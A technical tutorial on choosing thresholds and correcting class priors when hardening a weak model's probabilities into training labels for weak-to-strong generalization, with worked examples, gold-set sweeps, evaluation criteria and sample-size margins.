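# Choosing thresholds and correcting class priors when turning a weak model's probabilities into hard training labels

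## From probabilities to hard labels, and what happens to the class balance

Weak-to-strong training means training a model, the student, on labels from a less capable one, the weak model. The weak model gives each unlabelled example a probability of belonging to some class, and the student learns from either those probabilities or yes-or-no labels derived from them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) proposed this set-up as a stand-in for a future problem, in which humans have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In its experiments, the students usually did better than their supervisors. Pseudo-labelling, an older, related method from semi-supervised learning, uses a classifier to label data that it or a successor then trains on.

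Turning a probability into a yes-or-no label requires a threshold, which determines how many examples land in each class. If one class is much rarer, the obvious threshold of one half can leave it with almost no labels, even if every probability from the weak model is correct.

### The pipeline

Burns and colleagues split a dataset with true labels in two, keeping related examples (such as two answers to the same question) in the same half. They finetune a small pretrained model, the weak model, on one half using the true labels. They run it on the other half and use its predictions as weak labels in place of the true ones. They then train a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on the true labels and treat its performance as the ceiling.

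The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak model is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copies all of its supervisor's labels, including the errors, has a PGR of 0. When Burns and colleagues used plain finetuning to train GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, they typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks.

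Outside an experiment, nobody has true labels for the second half. The weak model scores those examples because labelling them by hand would cost too much, or because no human can do it reliably.

Hardening, an optional step between scoring the pool and training the student, replaces each probability with a single class. Burns and colleagues skipped it on their language tasks and trained the student on the probabilities themselves. In their chess experiments, the weak model had to produce a move, and they used its most likely move as the label, so those labels were hard from the start. Hardening is the norm in pseudo-labelling. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) describes the dominant practice as cutting a calibrated probability at a confidence level, typically 0.9 or 0.95.

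Hard labels are unavoidable when the labelling source gives only a verdict or the training code accepts only classes. Otherwise, theory leans towards keeping the scores. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied an idealised setting in which the weak labels are close to random guesses. They concluded from the case with many labels that the weak model's raw scores are worth using when available.

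This pipeline uses true labels only to train the weak model and to run the final test. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with open models, lists a data split for each of these uses and two splits with weak labels, one for training the student and one for deciding when to stop. Burns and colleagues measured how much it would help to use true labels for the stopping decision. On the language tasks, stopping when the student's accuracy on true labels was highest raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping according to the weak labels. They call this "cheating" and do not count it as a method, because their scenario assumes that no true labels are available for this decision.

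A gold set is a small random sample of the pool with trusted labels, paid for so that they can legitimately be used to set the threshold. After the weak model has scored the pool, the gold labels can inform the choice of threshold or a correction to the scores before the scores are converted to hard labels. The weak model's training labels are a poor substitute because the model has already fitted them, and the data they came from may have had different class proportions. EleutherAI reached a similar view about the student model, that checking whether it has generalised in the desired direction requires a signal more reliable than the weak supervision.

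### Labels, priors and calibration

Suppose the pool consists of 100,000 chatbot replies, and we want to label each one by whether it contains harmful advice. Harmful replies are the positive class.

A weak model that gives a reply a 0.3 probability of being harmful has produced a soft label: 0.3 for harmful, 0.7 for harmless. A hard label names only one class, such as "harmless". *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) draws the same distinction between a single correct class and a distribution over classes. The threshold is the probability above which an example is labeled positive (here, harmful), so this reply is negative at a threshold of 0.5 and positive at 0.25. With two classes, picking the more probable one is the same as using a threshold of 0.5, so people often use that threshold without having chosen it.

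The class prior is the true proportion of a class in a dataset. If 10,000 of the 100,000 replies are harmful, the prior of the positive class is 10%. The hardened share is the proportion of replies that hardening labels positive, and nothing so far forces it to equal the prior.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies: among the replies that it scores at 0.3, 30% are harmful. With $G = 1$ for a positive example, $G = 0$ for a negative one and $p$ for the score, the condition reads

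$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid p] = p.$$

Calibration depends on the data, so a weak model can be calibrated on data like its training set but not on a pool with a different mix of classes. Kurbucz distinguishes a stricter version, which requires calibration within every group defined by some further variables. A model could be calibrated overall while overstating harm in long replies and understating it in short ones. Overall calibration is enough for counting how many examples fall in each class. It is a plausible assumption, at least on balanced benchmarks, where Burns and colleagues describe their weak labels as typically well calibrated.

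### Thresholds before training and during training

The same literature also uses "threshold" at a later point, and the two uses are easy to confuse because both look like $I[f(x) > t]$, an indicator that equals 1 when a model's output exceeds $t$.

Thresholding converts the weak model's scores into a fixed set of hard labels before the student's training begins. If the threshold is badly placed, the student trains on the same wrong class balance in every epoch.

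The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues instead hardens the student's own predictions during training. At each step, the training target is a mixture of the weak label and the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, so the student can keep a confident prediction that disagrees with the weak label. The loss uses each rounded prediction only for that step. The rounding threshold also changes during training. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch lies above it, and EleutherAI uses the median of the latest 32 predictions.

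Either can be used without the other. On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues combined soft weak labels with hardened student predictions. The public code for the experiments, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), stores a soft and a hard label for every example the weak model scores, but the training loop reads only the soft one, and rounding happens in the loss function.

### Why one half changes the class balance

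Calibration pins down the average score. Averaging the condition above over the whole pool gives

$$\pi = \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}[p],$$

where $\pi$ is the class prior. Anyone who has calibrated scores can therefore read off the proportion of positives by taking a mean, with no labels at all. The hardened share is a different quantity,

$$h(t) = P(p > t),$$

and it depends only on how many scores lie on each side of $t$, not on how far from it they lie. Take the bluntest case, a weak model that gives every reply a score of 0.3 in a pool where 30% are harmful. It is perfectly calibrated, its mean score is 30%, and a threshold of one half labels nothing as harmful.

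The gap between the two has a simple reading. The hardened positives are the true positives plus the false positives; the actual positives are the true positives plus the false negatives. Subtracting one from the other, and using calibration to write the errors in terms of the scores,

$$h(t) - \pi = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(1-p)\,I[p>t]]}_{\text{false positives}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p\,I[p\le t]]}_{\text{false negatives}}.$$

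Hardening preserves the class balance exactly when it produces as many false positives as false negatives. A threshold of one half does this when scores are spread symmetrically around one half, but usually not when positives are rare, because most of the positives are then among the many examples with low scores. A thousand examples scored at 0.08 contain about 80 positives, and hardening labels all of them negative, even though negative is the more likely label for each example.

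Hardening does not always shrink the rare class. If a calibrated model gave a score of 0.6 to a sixth of the pool and zero to the rest, the prior would be 10%, but the rare class would make up nearly 17% of the hard labels. The direction depends on whether the model concentrates probability on a few examples or spreads it thinly over many. Weak models on hard tasks probably tend to spread it thinly.

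A threshold of one half still gives the highest expected accuracy of any threshold. For an example with score $p$, the label "positive" is right with probability $p$ and the label "negative" with probability $1-p$, so thresholding at one half means choosing the label more likely to be right. But choosing the more likely label for each of 100,000 examples does not produce a pool with the right class proportions.

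### A pool with 10% positives

An example shows how large the gap can get. If the scores of the 100,000 replies follow a Beta(1,9) distribution, their density on the interval from 0 to 1 is $9(1-p)^8$, which is highest at zero and falls steadily. The mean score is 1/10, so the class prior is 10% if the weak model is calibrated. Kurbucz also uses Beta distributions to simulate scores when testing his formulas, and at his default settings, a group with 10% positives gets a distribution almost identical to Beta(1,9). He draws each true label with probability equal to its score, which makes the scores calibrated by construction.

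The share of scores above $t$ is

$$h(t) = (1-t)^9,$$

which at one half is $1/512$, or about 0.2%. The scores above a threshold keep the same shape, squeezed into the remaining interval, so their mean lies a tenth of the way from $t$ to 1. At one half that is 0.55, and by calibration 0.55 is also the precision, the fraction of hardened positives that really are positive. In round numbers the pool then looks like this:

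| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened to positive | 107 | 88 | 195 |
| Hardened to negative | 9,893 | 89,912 | 99,805 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Recall, the fraction of actual positives that get a positive label, is about 0.011. Actual positives make up 10% of the pool, but only 0.2% of the pool gets a positive label, and nearly half of those labels are wrong.

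Accuracy does not reveal the problem. The hard labels are right for 90.02% of the pool, while a rule that calls every reply harmless is right for 90.00%, so thresholding the weak model's probabilities at one half adds only about 20 correct labels per 100,000. A PGR computed from accuracy has the same limitation. If the ceiling model reaches 95%, a student that has learned to call every reply harmless would get a PGR of about −0.004, which suggests that it is no better than its supervisor but not that it fails to detect any harmful replies.

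The scores contain much more information than the hard labels. A randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 76% of the time. Converting scores to hard labels at a threshold of 0.5 discards nearly all of that ordering, since replies scored 0.45 and 0.01 get the same label. In simulations, *Learning with Confidence* (2024) found that models fitted to soft labels came closer to the true parameters than models fitted to hard ones, and that the difference grew with class imbalance.

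Kurbucz examines how hard labels affect estimates of the difference in some outcome between the two classes. He shows that they multiply the true difference by a factor that anyone can compute from the scores alone, before running the regression. With no other variables to control for, the factor is the share of truly positive examples among those labeled positive minus the share among those labeled negative. For the Beta(1,9) pool with a threshold of one half, that is 0.55 minus 0.10, or 0.45. If users complained about harmful replies 20 percentage points more often than about harmless ones, the hard labels would put the difference at 9 points, even if the weak model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated. His result concerns regression coefficients, and he states explicitly that it does not cover classification accuracy.

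Similar patterns appear in practice. *Gradient-based Sampling for Class Imbalanced Semi-supervised Object Detection* (2024) reports that under a fixed threshold, the pseudo-labels of minority classes had relatively high precision but extremely low recall. *Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier* (2022) found that FixMatch, a widely used method that keeps only confident predictions, produced pseudo-labels heavily skewed towards the majority classes on an image dataset whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026), on image segmentation, adjusts the threshold for each class based on how poorly the model has learned the class and how far it over- or under-predicts it. Using either signal alone brought recall on the rare classes to about 77%, and using both brought it to 86%.

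These results do not isolate the effect shown in the Beta example, because neural networks trained on imbalanced data may also assign too little probability to the rare classes. Miscalibration and hardening would then both reduce the number of rare-class labels. The Beta example shows that fixing the calibration would not, by itself, restore the missing labels.

### Why the benchmarks do not show it

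The weak-to-strong literature shows almost none of this because its datasets have roughly equal classes by design. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions. For multiple-choice data, they kept as many wrong answers as right ones. Wherever one class still exceeded 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples from that class until the classes were equal. The test sets are balanced too, so that guessing scores 50%.

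The same treatment would also work for the chatbot pool. Dropping 80,000 of the 90,000 harmless replies leaves 10,000 of each kind and multiplies the odds of harm at each old score by nine. A weak model that ranks replies equally well, but is calibrated for the balanced pool, would give 0.5 to a reply that used to get 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would label 54% of the pool positive, with 74% recall and 69% accuracy. The share of positive labels would still be four points above the prior, a gap too small for anyone to notice.

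Balancing the test set alone would have exposed the failure, because the original weak model with its threshold at one half would be right 50.5% of the time, barely above chance. The threshold looks harmless only when the pool is balanced too. But balancing a pool requires knowing which examples belong to the larger class, and we don't know that for a real pool.

Later work has kept the convention. For the SciQ science questions and a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, OpenAI's public code picks a right or wrong answer, or a preferred or rejected reply, with equal probability. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, is an exception because the code uses its original labels. EleutherAI uses the datasets of Burns and colleagues and measures performance by the area under the ROC curve, the ranking probability that came to 76% above. That measure doesn't use a threshold,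 so a badly placed one doesn't affect it.

More recently, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic search for better training methods on three yes-or-no tasks. In the coding task they balanced true and false labels at every level of difficulty, because a model could otherwise guess the label from the difficulty. Methods developed on balanced data can have that balance built in. One technique the agents found, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representations, and equalises the classes. On a pool with 10% positives, that step would impose class proportions far from the true ones.

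Burns and colleagues ran some preliminary trials on imbalanced data, using auxiliary losses that push the student's probabilities away from one half. They report negative results when the data was highly imbalanced.

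## Choosing the threshold on gold labels

A threshold of 0.5 gives the pool of 100,000 replies 195 positive labels, when it should have 10,000. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that the default of 0.5 is probably not the best choice for a given task. A few lines of code can search for a better threshold on a gold set, but deciding what to optimise is harder. On this pool, five reasonable criteria give five different thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, and the share of replies labelled positive ranges from 0.2% to 39%.

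### The sweep

The weak model scores the gold set, and the examples are sorted from highest score to lowest. The threshold starts above the top score and moves down past one example at a time. At each position, the chosen criterion is computed using the gold labels. The threshold with the best value is then applied to the pool.

Two thresholds between the same neighbouring scores produce identical labels, so a gold set of $n$ examples allows at most $n+1$ different sets of labels. Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (2006), therefore try only the observed scores as thresholds. *HyPAC* (2026), a method for dividing annotation work between a language model and human experts, sweeps the model's uncertainty scores in the same way.

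Take ten gold replies with scores of 0.62, 0.55, 0.40, 0.22, 0.17, 0.12, 0.09, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, of which the first, third and fifth are harmful. The first stops of the sweep look like this, with F1 standing for the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Threshold between | Positive labels | Correct labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.55 and 0.62 | 1 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 and 0.55 | 2 | 7 | 0.40 |
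| 0.22 and 0.40 | 3 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 0.17 and 0.22 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| 0.12 and 0.17 | 5 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 0.09 and 0.12 | 6 | 7 | 0.67 |

F1 is highest with five positive labels, while matching the true number of harmful replies gives three. Three thresholds tie for the highest accuracy, and such ties are common in small gold sets. Sheng and Ling break ties by choosing the optimum with the widest valley around it, because a small change in the threshold does the least damage there. Here, that rule would put the threshold between 0.22 and 0.40.

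Sheng and Ling had no separate gold set and searched for the threshold on the classifier's own training examples. To avoid overfitting, they used ten-fold cross-validation, so each example was scored by a model that had not seen it. Cross-validation is unnecessary with a gold set that the weak model never trained on, although a threshold chosen on few labels still has sampling error.

### The best threshold for each criterion

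If the weak model is calibrated, we can also calculate the best threshold for each criterion by working out how the criterion changes when the label of an example with score $p$ changes from negative to positive.

For accuracy, which counts every error equally, this gives the familiar threshold of one half.

Suppose instead that a false positive costs $c_{FP}$ and a false negative $c_{FN}$. A positive label then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and a negative one of $p\,c_{FN}$, so the positive label is cheaper when

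$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold from a general table of losses. If missing a harmful reply is three times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold is 0.25. Conversely, anyone who uses a threshold $t$ is treating a missed positive as $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, proves a version of the threshold result for documents that can carry several labels, and shows that the extra loss from miscalibration is at most the average gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

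Balanced accuracy is the average of two fractions, the share of positives labelled positive and the share of negatives labelled negative. Each positive therefore has weight $1/\pi$ and each negative $1/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the class prior. Labelling an example positive raises expected balanced accuracy when its probability $p$ of being positive satisfies $p/\pi > (1-p)/(1-\pi)$, which simplifies to $p > \pi$, so the best threshold is the class prior. Balancing the pool and keeping the threshold at one half has the same effect. Elkan gives the general rule for rebalancing training data this way, but he recommends training on the data as they are and moving the threshold, because changing the class mix has little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods he examined.

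Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* that, under mild conditions, applying an empirically chosen threshold to a suitable probability estimate gives a balanced accuracy that approaches the best possible as the amount of data grows.

F1 is less simple because it does not add up example by example. If $TP$ is the proportion of the pool that is positive and labelled positive, and $h$ is the hardened share, then

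$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{h + \pi}.$$

Moving a small share $\delta$ of examples with score $p$ into the positive class adds $2p\delta$ to the numerator of F1 and $\delta$ to its denominator. F1 rises if $2p$ is greater than its current value. The optimal threshold is therefore half the F1 it achieves. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this result and a version for uncalibrated scores in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

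Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot be above 0.5. It also depends on the other examples in the batch. Lipton and colleagues note that an example scoring 0.1 gets a positive label if that is the highest score in its batch. If the batch is large and everything else scores 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so the same example gets a negative label. If a weak model has learned nothing and gives every reply a score of 0.1, labelling all 100,000 replies harmful gives the highest expected F1. Lipton and colleagues found this to be a practical danger when tagging biomedical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. If a model loses the features that predict a rare term, tuning each term's threshold separately for F1 makes the model assign that term frequently.

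The last option is to choose $t$ so that the hardened share $h(t)$ equals the prior $\pi$. In practice, one measures the proportion of positives in the gold set and labels the same proportion of the pool positive, starting from the highest scores. Kumar compares several strategies, including a similar one that sets the threshold so that the average number of predicted labels per document matches the average in the gold set. When the hardened share equals the prior, there are as many false positives as false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. An exact match can be impossible when many examples share a score. For instance, if a sixth of the replies in a pool score 0.6 and the rest score zero, a threshold can only label none, a sixth or all of them positive.

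### The Beta(1,9) pool under five criteria

For the pool with Beta(1,9) scores and 10% positives, the share of examples scoring above $t$ is $h = (1-t)^9$ and the precision is $0.1 + 0.9t$, as derived earlier. Recall is their product divided by 0.1, the share of positives. F1 is highest at the threshold where $t = h/(1+h)$, which gives $t \approx 0.165$.

| Criterion | Threshold | Hardened share | Precision | Recall | F1 | Label accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
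|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.2% | 0.550 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 90.0% | 50.5% |
| Missed positive costs three times as much | 0.250 | 7.5% | 0.325 | 0.244 | 0.28 | 87.4% | 59.4% |
| Match the class prior | 0.226 | 10.0% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.30 | 86.1% | 61.3% |
| F1 | 0.165 | 19.7% | 0.248 | 0.491 | 0.33 | 80.1% | 66.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.100 | 38.7% | 0.190 | 0.736 | 0.30 | 66.0% | 69.4% |

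Matching the prior produces the right number of positive labels, but only 3,032 of the 10,000 are correct. Label accuracy falls from 90% to about 86%, which is worse than labeling every reply harmless. No threshold can do much better on every measure at once, because this weak model separates the classes too poorly.

F1 barely changes between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.226, staying between 0.30 and 0.33, while the hardened share varies almost fourfold. Someone who tunes for F1 on a modest gold set could therefore choose any threshold in that range by chance, and the resulting class balance could vary widely. If the class balance matters, it is safer to fix it directly.

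### Which criterion suits the student

All five criteria measure label quality, but the aim is to train a good student model. Each is a reasonable proxy for that aim under different conditions.

Maximising label accuracy makes sense if every wrong label does the same harm and the goal is for the student to be right as often as possible on data like the pool. The cost rule suits a student whose errors have known and unequal consequences. Balanced accuracy suits a student that will be used on equal numbers of each class, or whose users care equally about its error rate on each. F1 ignores true negatives, so it suits a student whose task is to find the positives. Matching the prior makes sense when the student's probabilities or overall positive rate will matter later, because a model trained on hard labels with log loss learns an average positive rate close to that of its labels.

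The most accurate labels can still be nearly useless for training. Write $a$ for recall and $b$ for the false positive rate, the share of harmless replies that get a positive label. If the labelling errors strike at random within each class, a reply $x$ with true probability $q(x)$ of being harmful gets a positive label with probability

$$b + (a-b)\,q(x).$$

This is what the student can learn from the labels. It rises with $q(x)$, so the student can in principle learn the right ranking, but the slope $a-b$ determines how strongly the labels reflect that ranking. At a threshold of one half, the slope is about 0.01, so a certainly harmful reply is about one percentage point more likely to be labelled positive than a certainly harmless one. At the matched threshold the gap is 23 points, and at 0.1 it is 39.

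A steeper slope comes with more false positives, so the lowest threshold is not necessarily the best. The correlation between the hard label and the truth takes both into account. It is 0.07 at one half and between 0.21 and 0.25 at the other four thresholds, so moving away from one half matters much more than the choice among the other four. Real labelling errors fall on examples that are hard for the weak model rather than at random within a class, and a capable student may learn to reproduce them. The calculation therefore overestimates what the student can recover, but it explains why a student can learn less from labels that are 90% accurate than from labels that are 66% accurate.

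Some annotation projects state their goal as a constraint. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), which detects rare human values in sentences, takes the threshold with the highest recall among those with a precision of at least 0.40. On the Beta(1,9) pool, this rule would give a threshold of one third and find only 10% of the harmful replies. *SESR-Eval* (2025), on screening abstracts for literature reviews, puts recall first, because a wrongly excluded paper is harder to recover than a wrongly included one. It suggests aiming for a recall above 0.95 with a precision around 0.50, although F1 peaked in the middle of the models' rating scale. The weak model in our example could not meet that goal, because reaching 95% recall would mean labelling 71% of the pool positive, at a precision of 13%.

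A more direct test would be to train a student at each of several thresholds and compare the students on gold labels. That requires a training run per threshold, and most studies of annotation measure only the quality of the labels. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) at least considers training, since it uses a language model's labels to train a classifier as well as to check one. The model can decline to label an example. Its thresholds were chosen on separate samples with the aim of beating human annotators, but were deliberately not set for the highest attainable precision, because stricter thresholds would have left fewer examples labelled.

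### Why tuning also absorbs miscalibration

The formulas for the best threshold need calibrated scores, but the sweep does not. Suppose the weak model outputs the square of the correct probability, so that 0.226 becomes 0.051 and 0.1 becomes 0.01. The mean score falls to 1.8%, and someone who knows the true prior and sets the threshold at 0.1 to maximise balanced accuracy gets a hardened share of 3.3% instead of 38.7%. But squaring does not change the order of the replies, so the sweep tests the same cuts and selects the same one, now at a threshold of 0.01, which gives the same hard labels as the calibrated model.

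*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that, for F1 and related measures, any score that ranks examples in the same order as their true probabilities is optimal once its threshold is tuned. The same argument applies to every criterion computed from the confusion matrix. Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically for naive Bayes classifiers, because their ranking tends to be right but their probabilities are usually too extreme for the cost formula, which assumes true probabilities. Sheng and Ling compared the two kinds of threshold using decision trees on 12 datasets, at cost ratios from 2:1 to 20:1. The tuned threshold clearly beat the one from the formula on nine datasets and tied on one.

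Tuning the threshold cannot fix a model that ranks examples in the wrong order. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) includes an artificial, highly imbalanced dataset on which the best possible F1 is 67.5%. Without tuning, the best classifier reached 58.0%. With tuning, two kinds of support vector machine reached the optimum, but logistic regression never got past 56.5%, because its straight boundaries could not follow the curved contours of the true probabilities. Similarly, a single threshold cannot correct a weak model that errs in opposite directions on long and short replies, though a separate threshold for each group could.

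Tuning the threshold on gold labels accounts for the pool's class proportions only if the gold set comes from the pool. A threshold tuned on data with different proportions may work poorly on the pool, in which case one can either retune it or correct the scores for the new prior.

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, found no useful relationship between calibration error and the gain in F1 from tuning across 540 runs (a correlation of −0.09). That makes sense because tuning corrects both miscalibration and the distance between 0.5 and the best threshold for the criterion, which exists even when scores are perfectly calibrated. On the Beta(1,9) pool, where the calibration error is zero, tuning raises F1 from 0.02 to 0.33.

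### More than two classes

With several classes, a weight for each class takes the place of the threshold. Multiply the probability of each class by its weight and choose the largest product:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k\; w_k\,p_k.$$

Equal weights give the usual rule of choosing the most probable class. With two classes, weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ are equivalent to a threshold of $w_0/(w_0+w_1)$.

Elkan's general rule is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. If a mistake on a true member of class $k$ costs $c_k$, whatever the wrong label, then choosing class $j$ has an expected cost of

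$$\sum_{k\neq j} c_k\,p_k = \sum_k c_k\,p_k - c_j\,p_j.$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every choice, so the class with the lowest expected cost is the one with the largest $c_j p_j$, and the costs are the weights. To maximise recall averaged over the classes, the weights are $1/\pi_k$. If three classes make up 80%, 15% and 5% of a pool and an example has probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the products are 0.75, 1.67 and 3, and the example goes to the rarest class. There is no such formula for matching the class proportions, so one raises the weights of classes with too few labels, lowers the weights of those with too many, and repeats until the proportions match.

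Marchetti, Legnaro and Guastavino (2025), in *Multiclass threshold-based classification*, subtract a separate threshold $\tau_k$ from each class's probability $p_k$, whereas the rule above multiplies. The thresholds sum to 1, and an example goes to the class with the largest $p_k - \tau_k$. To tune the thresholds, they try a grid of combinations, compute the score with each class in turn as the positive one, and average the scores. They report consistent improvements over choosing the most probable class across several networks and datasets, including sunspot images in three unequal classes.

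Searching a full grid is practical only for a few classes. In steps of 0.02, there are 1,326 combinations for three classes and more than 12 billion for ten. *DRAGON* (2026), a classifier that assigns topics to software repositories, adjusts the threshold for one class at a time and cycles through the classes until the improvement becomes negligible. Its objective is F1 plus a bonus for covering more of the classes, to guard against rare topics disappearing from the labels.

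Weights correct less miscalibration than a threshold does, because with several classes there is no single ranking of examples to preserve. They can correct a model that inflates one class by a constant factor, or one that is uniformly overconfident, meaning that it raises every probability to the same power and rescales, but they don't fully correct other distortions.

### Threshold tuning for language-model annotators

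*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the chatbot example. Jev is a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text with a probability. The researchers used it to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, including deception and compliance with harmful requests, in 7,193 examples from 44 benchmarks. The median F1 was 0.706 with a threshold of 0.5, 0.793 with a threshold fitted on ten labelled examples, and 0.822 with a threshold chosen by cross-validation on half of each benchmark.

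These gains depended heavily on whether the labels were validated. Guo and colleagues call a label validated if it follows mechanically from a known correct answer or if someone has checked the automatic scorer against humans. On benchmarks without validated labels, tuning the threshold by cross-validation raised the median F1 from 0.678 to 0.853, mostly because of four benchmarks where Jev ranked the examples well but scored them too low. On validated labels, the cross-validated threshold did no better than 0.5 (0.694 against 0.721), and fitting the threshold on ten labels lowered F1 by 0.025. Guo and colleagues still recommend fitting on ten labels. Their results support that advice when the scores are visibly too low, but support it less when the only reason to doubt 0.5 is that it is the default.

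Guo and colleagues also use the half-of-F1 rule to check whether Jev's low median best threshold, 0.35, is a sign of underconfidence. Calibrated scores would have had their best threshold at about 0.42, so most of the distance from one half comes from F1 itself. Tuning the threshold helped little on replies from GPT-3.5. Jev ranked these replies as well as the benchmark's own scorer did but agreed less with human labels (0.668 against 0.790 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance), and the best threshold in hindsight raised Jev's kappa only to 0.688.

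Kumar used 200 labelled examples per dataset to set thresholds for language models that answer a separate yes-or-no question about each possible label of a document. He compared one threshold for all labels, one per label, and one that matches the average number of labels, and kept whichever had the highest F1 on the 200 examples. He used the same examples to choose the wording of the question and a temperature, a number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. For a single model the temperature is redundant, because it preserves the order of the scores, so moving the threshold can offset any change in it. Making this many choices on one small set is a reason to evaluate the result on separate data, as Kumar does.

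Smaller studies report gains of a few points. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) set a threshold for each of three languages using F1 averaged over the two classes, and reports a usual improvement of 2 to 5 points. The threshold for Italian, where the model was less confident, was 0.42. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) used a fine-tuned language model to judge whether each of two statements, A and B, was valid for Sri Lankan respondents. The model accepted B too often. Thresholds chosen by five-fold cross-validation, 0.92 for B and 0.16 for A when B was rejected, raised accuracy from 0.890 to 0.916. Both accuracies appear to come from the folds used to choose the thresholds, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

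Musayev's evidence is broader but does not involve language models. He trained four standard classifiers on 45 yes-or-no tasks and chose each threshold by F1 on held-out examples. Tuning helped in 138 of the 180 combinations of task and classifier and hurt in 31, with an average gain of 0.059. The gain was about zero when the ratio of negatives to positives was below five to one, peaked at 0.120 when it was between 15 and 40 to one, and fell to 0.045 when it was above 100 to one. Musayev suspects that the most imbalanced tasks had too few held-out positives to locate the best threshold. Thirty of the tasks were synthetic and the rest came from only three sources, so the exact ratios may not carry over. Classifiers that ranked examples well tended to gain slightly less from tuning, which is mildly encouraging for weak models.

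In literature reviews, by contrast, people sometimes set the threshold without gold labels. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), a browser tool in which a language model screens abstracts, gives the user a slider that shows how many papers each threshold would include. According to its documentation, the best setting depends on how common relevant papers are, which the user has to estimate. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) sorted 3,233 papers by score and cut at 0.90, where the scores began to fall steeply, which kept 569 papers. Human reviewers then checked the screening, and against their consensus it had a precision of 0.933 and a recall of 0.909. The method worked because most relevant papers got high scores, and the scores fell sharply after them. The Beta(1,9) scores have no such plateau at the top, so the shape of their curve wouldn't indicate where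 to cut.

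## How many gold labels a threshold needs, and when to leave examples unlabelled

The best thresholds in the table above come from the known distribution of the whole pool. In practice, a sweep can use only the gold set, and when positives are rare, few gold labels help estimate recall. A random gold set of 200 replies from the pool with 10% positives contains about 20 harmful ones, give or take 4, and every estimate of recall depends on those.

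Small sampling differences can therefore move the threshold a long way. About 19 of the 200 gold replies score between 0.165, where F1 peaks on the pool, and 0.226, where the hardened share matches the prior. On average, nearly four of the 19 are harmful. If two or fewer are harmful and the rest of the gold set is typical, F1 is higher at 0.226 than at 0.165, and the hardened share falls from 20% to 10%. This happens in about a quarter of gold sets.

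### The margin of error for recall

Suppose 6 of the 20 harmful gold replies score above 0.226. The estimated recall is then 30%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 15% to 52%. The false positive rate is known to within about 4 points because it is estimated from 180 harmless replies. The hardened share has no sampling error because the weak model has scored the entire pool.

The Wilson interval is valid for a threshold fixed before anyone looks at the gold labels. A sweep compares many thresholds, so it needs a margin that holds for all of them at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses to put a band around an unknown distribution, gives one. Recall at threshold $t$ is the share of positives that score above $t$, so a band around the distribution of positive scores is also a band around recall. With $m$ positives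 in the gold set, measured recall is within

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true recall at every threshold simultaneously, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 20 positives and 95% confidence, $\Delta$ is 30 percentage points. An observed recall of 30% is then compatible with anything from 0% to 60%.

| Random gold labels | Expected positives | Margin at one fixed threshold (recall near 30%) | Margin at all thresholds |
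|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | ±19 points | ±30 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | ±9 | ±14 |
| 3,000 | 300 | ±5 | ±8 |
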